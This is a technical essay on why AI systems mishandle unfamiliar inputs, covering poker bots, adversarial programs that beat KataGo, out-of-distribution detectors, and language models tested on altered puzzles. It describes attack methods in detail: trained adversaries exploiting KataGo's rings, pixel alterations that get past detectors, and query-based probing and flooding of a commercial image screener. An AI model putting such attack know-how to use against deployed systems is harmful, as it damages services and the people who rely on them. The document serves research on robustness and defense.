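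Expert opinion is not a reliable substitute for such a count. Claudico sometimes bluffed by betting about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700, and Polk and the program's developers agreed that it chose poor hands for this, ones that did nothing to reduce the chance that the opponent held a very strong hand. (Holding the three of spades, for instance, rules out an opposing flush that contains that card.) The developers removed the largest bets partway through the match, but Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money with those bets.

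### Libratus and the bets its opponents used

In January 2017, Libratus played four top professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a statistical significance of 99.98%, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

Libratus used nested subgame solving to respond to the exact bet later in a hand, but early in the hand it played from its precomputed blueprint. Most of the bet sizes in the blueprint were round fractions or multiples of the pot that had been common among earlier competition programs. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a component called the *self-improver*, which computed strategies for branches missing from the blueprint and added them during the match. Computing a response to every missing bet in advance was impossible, so the bets the professionals actually made determined which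 branches were added.

Opponents usually exploit a program by finding a bet it handles badly and repeating that bet. The self-improver makes this less effective, because repeating a bet makes it a priority to fix. The defense is less useful against an opponent who keeps switching to new bet sizes, because the self-improver can respond only to bets it has already seen.

Claudico lost and Libratus won, a difference of 239 mbb per hand, but better handling of unfamiliar bets may explain only part of it. Libratus also distinguished every possible hand in actual play, whereas Claudico grouped similar hands together after the first betting round. The win also doesn't show that Libratus was close to perfect play.

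### Training a program to beat KataGo

Like people, a program can search for an AI system's weaknesses by playing against it, and researchers can train one to do so. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

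KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network, trained by playing against itself, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It can also search through possible continuations before it moves. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, and estimate that about 64 to 128 visits per move are enough for KataGo to play better than any person.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched more. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

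The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in succession instead of placing a stone. KataGo without search would pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and the adversary then passed too. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost every game.

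Researchers trained another adversary against KataGo with the added rule, and it found a different weakness. The first two rows of the table show how often it won against this version, and the last two show how often it won against the original.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
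| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so searching more is not a practical defense. The adversary reached only a novice's rank on a public Go server, and amateurs beat it.

### The ring that KataGo fails to save

The adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link into a ring. The adversary gradually surrounds this ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

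In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, the adversary set up the inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. The researchers think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

Search helps KataGo detect the danger, but the adversary also learned to set traps further ahead. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

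People can use the attack too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a public server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. The trained adversary beat Leela Zero in only 6.1% of games, partly because it kept using KataGo's network to predict Leela Zero's moves. The expert had learned a general plan that he could adapt to each program.

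Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A severe weakness can therefore go undiscovered through years of ordinary play, even if people can easily exploit it once shown how.

### Three attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

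In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. For the second defense, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighboring points, whereas a vision transformer can combine information from distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

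| Defended program | Its visits per move | Attack | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | ring | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | ring, another adversary | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | ring | 78% |

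The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096 visits. But training the adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

Each defense worked well against attacks that the program had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time when it used 256 visits. The next adversary would then use a ring of a different size, in a different place or with a differently shaped group inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one did not reliably protect it against the next. Producing new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. A method that found varied attacks with less computing power would let a program train against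 many more of them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection might eventually make the program resistant to new attacks as well.

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. An unfamiliar rule therefore cannot explain the mistake, although the arrangement of stones may have been unfamiliar.

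A Go expert on the team was able to copy several of the new attacks by hand, including the one against the vision transformer.

### Whether KataGo's mistake is a nearest-category failure

Claudico's two folds clearly came from the nearest-category rule in its code. KataGo has no such written rule, so it would take experiments to find out whether its network treats a ring as some more familiar kind of group.

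The idea has some support. Large rings in danger of capture are very rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested that the convolutional network judges groups with a local method that fails on larger ones. For example, it might count the empty points next to a group by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a group with branches but no loop, this can count every point once. In a ring, the totals could go all the way around and include the same points again, making a group in danger look safe. On this account, the network miscalculates because it applies a method suited to familiar groups to an unfamiliar one. It does not mistake the ring for any particular known group.

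The vision transformer has the same weakness, so Wu's explanation can't be complete if it depends on the convolutional network. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. Tseng and colleagues think the likelier cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that sets such traps, so its way of judging groups can remain wrong without making it lose.

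An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the nearest-category explanation. They broke a doomed ring by changing the color of one stone. This did not affect the safety of any group or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. If the network gave a ring the evaluation of the most similar board without one, the two evaluations should have been almost the same.

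That argument depends on comparing positions by the stones on the board, but the network may represent positions in a way that makes different boards more similar. Wang and colleagues found that breaking the ring changed a few parts of one late layer much more than the rest, and that training on ring positions changed the same parts in a similar way. Perhaps the network represents an endangered ring much as it represents a safe group. A researcher could check this by comparing the embeddings of endangered rings with those of many safe and endangered groups of other shapes.

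The passing mistake looks more like a familiar response used in the wrong position. After its last move, KataGo was about to lose by 86 points, but its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135. Passing is sensible for a player that far ahead. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary had led KataGo into positions very unlike those in its training games.

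## Detectors that reject unfamiliar inputs

The obvious remedy for forced labels is to add one more answer, "none of these", and teach the system when to use it.

Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, showed printed letters to a network that had learned handwritten digits. It labeled them as digits with an average confidence of about 86%. They then trained a network with an eleventh label, "dustbin", using 10,000 images of letters as examples of that label. This network put 99.96% of new letters in the dustbin, and its accuracy on digits was 99.47%, compared with 99.50% for the original. For CIFAR-10 photographs, a network with a dustbin label rejected 95.4% of images from unrelated classes, but accuracy on the known classes fell more, from 90.5% to 88.6%.

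These tests were easy because the training and test letters came from the same collection. Li and colleagues ran a harder test, training a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "none of these". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The network was using "none of these" as one more category and assigning inputs to it by resemblance.

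Most detectors use a network that has learned only the known classes, rather than one with an extra label for unfamiliar inputs. They compute a score from this network and reject any input whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Wherever the designer puts the threshold, the detector will usually reject some familiar inputs too.

Suppose a sorting office handles 10,000 envelopes, 100 of which carry a symbol that its machine never learned. A detector that accepts 95% of the 9,900 familiar envelopes sends the other 495 to a clerk. If it also catches 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, only 40 of its 535 rejections are correct. If a wrong label costs 10 euros and sending a familiar envelope to the clerk costs 1, the detector saves 400 euros but wastes 495, so the office is better off without it. If a wrong label costs 20 euros, the detector saves 800 euros and is worth having.

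### Four scores

The simplest score is the network's confidence, which researchers call the *maximum softmax probability*. The detector rejects inputs with low confidence. The *energy* score uses the category scores, z₁ to zₙ, without softmax's division:

energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

An energy-based detector treats inputs with low energy as familiar. Softmax gives the same confidence for category scores of 2, 1 and 0 as for scores of −3, −4 and −5, but the first set has an energy of −2.41 and the second has an energy of 2.59.

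Two other scores use the input's embedding, h. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far h is from the nearest class center, and gives more weight to directions in which the training embeddings vary little. If the coordinates vary independently, the squared distance to a center m is

(h₁ − m₁)²/v₁ + (h₂ − m₂)²/v₂ + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the coordinates around the class centers. The general formula, (h − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m), uses a matrix Σ that also records how the coordinates vary together. The last score is the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

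distance = |h − tₖ|

where tₖ is the k-th closest training embedding to h. With k above 1, a single stray training example can't make everything around it look familiar.

Suppose a network that sorts fish uses embeddings of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The training perch lie at (1, 0), (3, 0), (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the training trout lie at the same points with h₁ negative. The class centers are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and within each class the variances of h₁ and h₂ are 0.5 and 0.125. The network's scores are h₁ − h₂ for perch and −h₁ − h₂ for trout. The table gives the four detector scores for four new fish, with k equal to 2.

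| Embedding | Confidence | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 2nd nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 3) | 0.98 | 1.0 | 72 | 3.2 |
| (2, −3) | 0.98 | −5.0 | 72 | 3.2 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | −0.7 | 8 | 1.0 |

The first fish looks like an ordinary perch. The next two are far from every training example, but the classifier's confidence is just as high for them because h₂ changes both category scores equally. The energy score flags the fish at (2, 3) but rates the one at (2, −3) as more familiar than the ordinary perch. Both distance scores flag both fish. The fish at (0, 0) has the lowest confidence because it is halfway between the classes, although it is much closer to the training data than the previous two.

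The two distance scores use nearness to decide whether the system should answer, while a nearest-category rule uses it to choose the answer. Both rely on the same embedding, so if it mistakenly puts a pike at (2, 0), among the perch, the system will probably accept the pike and call it a perch.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs have strangeness scores of 4, 5 and 7, and four familiar ones have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Matching each unfamiliar input with each familiar one gives 12 pairs. The unfamiliar input has the higher score in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

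The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. The *false positive rate at 95% acceptance*, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. In the sorting office, it was 60%. Some researchers use the same name for the reverse, the share of familiar inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

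### Similar and dissimilar unseen classes

Detection is harder when the unseen classes resemble the known ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on *near* cases, where the classes are similar, and on easier *far* cases. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near cases were photographs of other objects, and the far cases were digits, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROCs for some methods that work with an already trained network. ASH adjusts the network's internal features before computing a score.

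| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| k-th nearest example | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method was best on every dataset. Of these, ASH did best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. The highest near result on ImageNet was 82.2%, for ASH on a network trained on deliberately varied versions of its images. On CIFAR-10 it was 94.8%, for a network also trained on examples of unfamiliar images.

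The gap between near and far on ImageNet comes partly from how the test was designed. It is hard to say what is similar to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar collections into near and far by how well detectors did on them.

The problem persists in newer networks. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported an average FPR@95 of over 60% for 14 networks tested on ImageNet with confidence, energy and similar scores. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR@95 above 92% on sentence pairs from two other collections. Larger models with more training data did better, but progress on near cases was slow. Even for the largest image model they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, they estimated that any detector using its embeddings would have an error above 5%.

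Detectors also reject familiar things that look different from the training images, which loses answers that the classifier might have got right. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ImageNet test and counted them as familiar. For most methods, AUROC on near cases fell by more than 10 percentage points. The AUROC of the method that uses the classifier's confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near cases and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far cases.

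### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that even better confidence and distance scores could not reliably show whether an input came from a different source than the training data. A confidence score reflects doubt between known labels, and a distance score measures only whether an embedding is unusual.

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and could reasonably have several labels, so networks have low confidence in their classifications even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60%. The networks were also as confident about images of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as about familiar images, so the scores did little better than guessing at telling them apart.

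Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images to separate the sources of error in distance scores. An actual detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on, so the classifier's performance approximates the best that any detector using those embeddings could do. The classifier still made some errors because the embeddings of the two groups overlapped. Distance scores made further errors because they included directions that were irrelevant to the distinction. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so a designer would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

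The same difficulty affects programs that estimate how common each kind of input is in the training data. Li and colleagues consider familiar inputs that follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones that follow a curve of the same shape centered on 2. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a program that estimates only the familiar curve must treat them alike. But if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 88% that a 2 is unfamiliar and 0.25% that a −2 is, because unfamiliar inputs fall near 2 far more often than near −2.

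A reasonable reply to this criticism is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, just as a fever can help a doctor detect an infection. An AUROC of 96% in far cases is good enough for many purposes, and Li and colleagues accept that current methods sometimes achieve reasonable results. Rejecting an ambiguous image of a familiar class may also be desirable. If the aim is to avoid wrong labels, it matters little whether the mistake would have come from a new class or from a photograph that showed two things at once.

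Designers can also supply some of the missing information by training the network on examples of unfamiliar images, a method called *outlier exposure*. The network learns to give all its labels equal probability on these examples. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most of the unseen classes they tried, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the examples. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, in effect making the network unsure about images it could otherwise have recognized.

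The case for detectors that reject unfamiliar inputs is strongest when those inputs arrive by chance. A detector relies on a correlation between its score and how unfamiliar an input is, and an attacker who can alter inputs can try to break that correlation.

### Altering inputs to fool a detector

To test whether a detector can be fooled, researchers usually change an image's pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, to push the detector's score up or down. This can make an unfamiliar image score as familiar, so that the system accepts it, or a familiar image score as unfamiliar, so that the system refuses to answer. The tests below mostly assume an attacker who knows the network and the detector in full, and who may change each color value by up to 8 or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

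In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested two detectors for CIFAR-10 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. One detector, ODIN, rejected more than 78% of the unaltered images from each unfamiliar collection. When the images were altered by up to 16 steps, it accepted 97.4% of ImageNet photographs and 99.8% of digits. Sehwag and colleagues also steered the network towards a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. An attacker who succeeds at this gets past the detector and also chooses the system's response.

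The other detector relied on a network trained to be unsure about artificial images near the borders between classes. It missed at most 47.5% of altered images. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that their attack program could get little information from this network about which changes would help. If so, a better attack might get more altered images past the detector.

Three years later, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested many more detectors, including several designed to withstand attack. The table gives AUROCs for some of them on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps. ALOE and ATD were trained on altered images.

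| Detector | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, confidence | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The best detector on unaltered images was among the worst under attack. An AUROC of zero means that it rated every altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than every altered familiar one. Few real attackers could alter both kinds, so the two middle columns are often more relevant. Someone who submits unfamiliar images to a service controls only those images, while someone who wants to disrupt the service might tamper with familiar ones.

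### Training detectors to resist

The most common defense is *adversarial training*, a form of robust training that uses the most damaging alterations the training program can find. Applying it only to the known classes leaves the network vulnerable to attacks that start from unfamiliar inputs. Sehwag and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. An attacker obtained the chosen label 22.9% of the time when starting from a familiar image, 54.9% when starting from unrelated photographs, and 87.9% when starting from random noise. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 87.2%, compared with 95.1% for a similar network without it.

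The training therefore has to include altered unfamiliar images too. When Sehwag and colleagues added a "none of these" class with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALOE, a similar method that instead trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known labels when given an unfamiliar image. The paper reported an AUROC improvement of 58.4% under attack on CIFAR-10. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, that test allowed changes of only one step. With eight steps, and with both familiar and unfamiliar images altered, ALOE did worse than guessing.

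Another defense looked stronger than it was because its designers had tested it with attacks on the classifier rather than the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the detector's AUROC was 81.3% under that kind of attack but 54.4% when they attacked the detector itself.

The paper's own method, ATD, trains a separate network to tell familiar embeddings from unfamiliar ones. That network learns from altered CIFAR-10 images, altered photographs of food, and artificial embeddings that another network generates to fool it. On unaltered images, ATD's AUROC was about five points lower than that of the best detector in the table. In the hardest test, its AUROC was 69.3%, far better than its rivals', but it still ranked nearly a third of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images the wrong way round. Against alterations designed for other detectors, its AUROC was at least 86.5%, so an attacker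 who doesn't know the system is at a real disadvantage.

*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), a study of six detectors, found that adversarial training shows promise for making detectors more robust but somewhat reduces their detection performance.

A more recent defense needs no retraining. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and compute a familiarity score for each copy. They take the median, M, and the typical deviation from it, d. Their hypothesis is that scores for familiar images stay steady under noise, while those for unfamiliar images jump about. If M is above a threshold T, the final score is

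T + (M − T)(1 + λ/d)

where λ is a constant that sets the size of the reward for steadiness. If M is below T, the final score is simply M. Suppose T is 2, λ is 0.1, and two images both have a median of 3. If d is 0.05 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their final scores are 5 and 3.2, although the medians could not tell them apart.

The threshold keeps the method from rewarding images whose scores are consistently low. Stoica and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones by up to 40 AUROC points under attack and resisted attacks in both directions, whereas ODIN and a similar detector resisted only one. Adding more noise increased protection but worsened detection on unaltered images. These experiments do not rule out a stronger attack.

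### What a guarantee covers

A *certified* detector comes with a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change its decision about a particular input. Such a proof can use the distance from the input's embedding to the k-th nearest training example. If an alteration moves the embedding by a distance s, its distance to each training example changes by at most s, so its distance to the k-th nearest also changes by at most s.

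For the fish at (2, 3), that distance is 3.16. If the detector rejects anything above 1.5, an attacker must move the embedding by at least 1.66 to get the fish accepted. Suppose someone has proved that changing the input by one unit moves the embedding by at most 2 units. Then no input change smaller than 0.83 can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

The second step is the difficult one because, in an ordinary network, tiny changes to the pixels can move the embedding a long way. This is how a Mahalanobis detector's performance can fall from 99.5% to zero. Designers can train a network so that useful proofs become possible, but the restriction makes the network less accurate. Sehwag and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to make its labels provably stable under changes of up to 2 steps. It correctly classified 66.2% of unaltered images. Training the same network for stability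 under changes of up to 8 steps would have reduced this to 27.1%.

Even a valid guarantee applies only to the inputs for which it was established. Sehwag and colleagues also tested a digit classifier trained for provable stability. When they altered digits, they obtained the label they wanted 0.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% when they altered ImageNet photographs by the same amount. The training had made the labels stable only around digits. A certified detector has the same limitation. It can guarantee that a particular strange image will stay rejected after small changes, but an attacker can start from a different strange image that the detector already accepts.

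### Why the exploitable boundary moves

The courier who rounds weights to 2, 5 or 8 kilograms could also add a detector, by having the clerk refuse any parcel more than half a kilogram from a listed weight. The merchant could no longer send 6.4 kilograms for 5 euros, but he could still send 5.5. For parcels between 3.5 and 6.5 kilograms, the courier's greatest loss per parcel would fall from 1.50 euros to 0.50. If honest customers' parcels are evenly spread across that range, the clerk would also turn away two thirds of them. With a tolerance of a tenth of a kilogram, the greatest loss would be 0.10 euros, but the clerk would turn away 93% of the honest customers' parcels.

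The merging argument still applies, but only to the inputs that the detector accepts. The detector helps to the extent that it rejects the inputs that would benefit an opponent most, and unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to which inputs those are. The most useful input for an opponent may lie well inside the accepted set. This would happen if an embedding placed a valuable unfamiliar object among worthless familiar ones.

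An opponent can exploit a system's rejections just as it can exploit any other response. A poker program, for example, can always tell whether a bet size is outside its abstraction, but it still has to fold, call or raise. If it folded to every such bet, an opponent could bet an unfamiliar amount, such as 0.75 of the pot, with any two cards and win every time. Nested subgame solving works better than folding or rounding the bet to a familiar size because it computes a response to the actual bet.

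Many services send rejected inputs to human reviewers, so an attacker can waste the reviewers' time. Sehwag and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on a commercial program that screened images for explicit, violent or drug-related content. They altered 30 harmless images, and for each one they got the program to report every kind of objectionable content it could recognize. Someone with many accounts could upload such images in bulk and leave human moderators to sort through them. Attackers could flood a detector's review queue in the same way, by altering familiar images so that the detector rejects them as unfamiliar.

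Finally, the sender can learn something from each rejection about where the boundary lies. Against poker programs that use hard translation, about a hundred hands were enough to find the switching point. The attack on the screening program took about 3,000 queries on average and used only the confidence scores the program returned. Limiting queries, or returning less detail with each answer, would slow this kind of search.

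## Language models and altered versions of familiar problems

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves the wolf with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage, one will eat the other. The solution takes seven crossings, and on one of them he brings the goat back. If the puzzle is changed so that he has only the goat, he can row it across in one trip. A language model that still says to bring the goat back has answered the original puzzle instead of the altered one.

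Language models usually have no fixed list of labels to inspect, so researchers use altered problems like this to look for a nearest-category rule. They choose a problem that models can usually solve, change a detail so that the old answer becomes wrong, and compare accuracy on the two versions. The merging argument applies to a model that gives the old answer, because the model gives the same response to problems that need different ones. Anyone who knows the famous puzzle can also easily predict the mistake.

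A drop in accuracy can have other causes, so a good test needs further comparisons. The altered problem may be harder, which researchers could check by using new problems of equal difficulty that don't resemble any famous one. It may also be a trick question that people get wrong, which researchers can check by giving people the same problems.

### Puzzles with one changed detail

In 2023, researchers added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems to test whether language models would make mistakes, and by 2024 others were changing crucial conditions in more advanced mathematics. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to much simpler puzzles. Seventeen people collected children's puzzles and brain teasers from the internet and altered each one so that it looked almost the same but needed a different method. Changing only the numbers was not enough, because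 models handle new numbers well. The resulting collection, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese.

In one problem, a boat moves at 15 km/h in still water, and the river flows at 3 km/h. In the original version, the boat travels downstream from A to B in 8 hours. It moves at 18 km/h and covers 144 km, so the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts from A to B in 8 hours, so it covers only 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, gave 12 hours for both versions. It made the same mistake when the boat was "floating", but it noticed the change when the problem used both words together, so the arithmetic was evidently not too hard for it.

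The table shows some of the models' accuracy on the text problems, averaged over five attempts at each. For the last column, the models were told that the problem was correct and that they should follow its literal wording.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |
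| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | 80% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 35% | 13% | 14% |

Across models, accuracy fell by an average of 52 percentage points. Another model marked each answer only as right or wrong, so the drop includes every kind of error, not just repetitions of the answer to the original problem. Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could already solve, which makes the starting scores high. They did not include new, equally difficult puzzles for comparison, so some of the drop may come from difficulty alone.

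At least one altered problem is also a poor test. Four people must cross a river within 17 minutes using one swimming ring, which at most two can share. They need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross alone, and a pair moves at the speed of its slower member. In the original, someone has to keep bringing the ring back, and the best plan takes exactly 17 minutes. In the altered version, everyone but the slowest person can swim. That person can share the ring with the 5-minute swimmer while the other two swim, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. When Yan and colleagues gave o1 an English translation, its answer still had someone bring the ring back. The old plan is needlessly slow but not strictly wrong, because it still gets everyone across within 17 minutes.

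The image problems show more clearly how a familiar category can mislead a model. One uses a well-known illusion in which a column of identical shaded diamonds seems to get darker from top to bottom. The altered question is whether each diamond gets darker from top to bottom, and the answer is no. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% on the original image problems to 15% on the altered ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 63% to 38%. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models often began by naming the original illusion, while the Claude models usually did not. Naming it may have helped with the original questions and hurt with the altered ones, although the models differ in many other ways.

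### Typing errors, careless reading and memorization

Ignoring a small change to a familiar puzzle may be reasonable. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people who send a slightly odd version of a famous puzzle have mistyped it. A model that always answers the famous version will satisfy those 95, but it will fail a test in which every change is deliberate.

The instruction to follow the literal wording was meant to stop models from treating the alterations as typing errors. It raised o1's score by 11 points, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between altered and original problems. Even that gain may have come partly from more careful reading, so assumed typing errors seem to explain little of the failure. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 82% to 44%. In one case, the model declined to say whether a coin game was fair because the problem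 did not define "fair".

Careless reading would probably produce errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt at an altered problem had an independent 30% chance of success, o1 would have solved 83% of the problems (1 − 0.7⁵) at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 43%. Its errors were therefore concentrated in particular problems, either because their wording kept misleading it or because they were too hard. Long reasoning might have caught careless mistakes, but it did not improve Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on altered problems.

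Memorization is a more plausible explanation if it means remembering a method rather than a text, because a model that had stored only the words of the boat problem could not solve it with new numbers. Yan and colleagues also showed nine leading models the original problem and its solution before the altered one, which made the difference easier to spot. Accuracy rose by only 5 points on average, or 13 when they added the instruction. But models that did better on the original problems also tended to do better on the altered ones, with a correlation of 0.72, so stronger models were not merely better at remembering methods.

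### Medical questions

*Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), by Soffer and three colleagues, describes how models responded to altered versions of well-known problems. In one riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers rewrote the riddle to state that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that it was his mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system behind the study. In the usual version of another problem, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had agreed, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

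The researchers ran each question 10 times on seven models, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). Repetition helps distinguish consistent errors from occasional ones, but a few striking riddles can't show how often models make such mistakes with ordinary patients.

Exam questions allow a more systematic test. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was right. They asked six models to reason step by step through both versions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama 3.3 from 55 to 29. Across the six models, accuracy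 fell by 9 to 38 percentage points.

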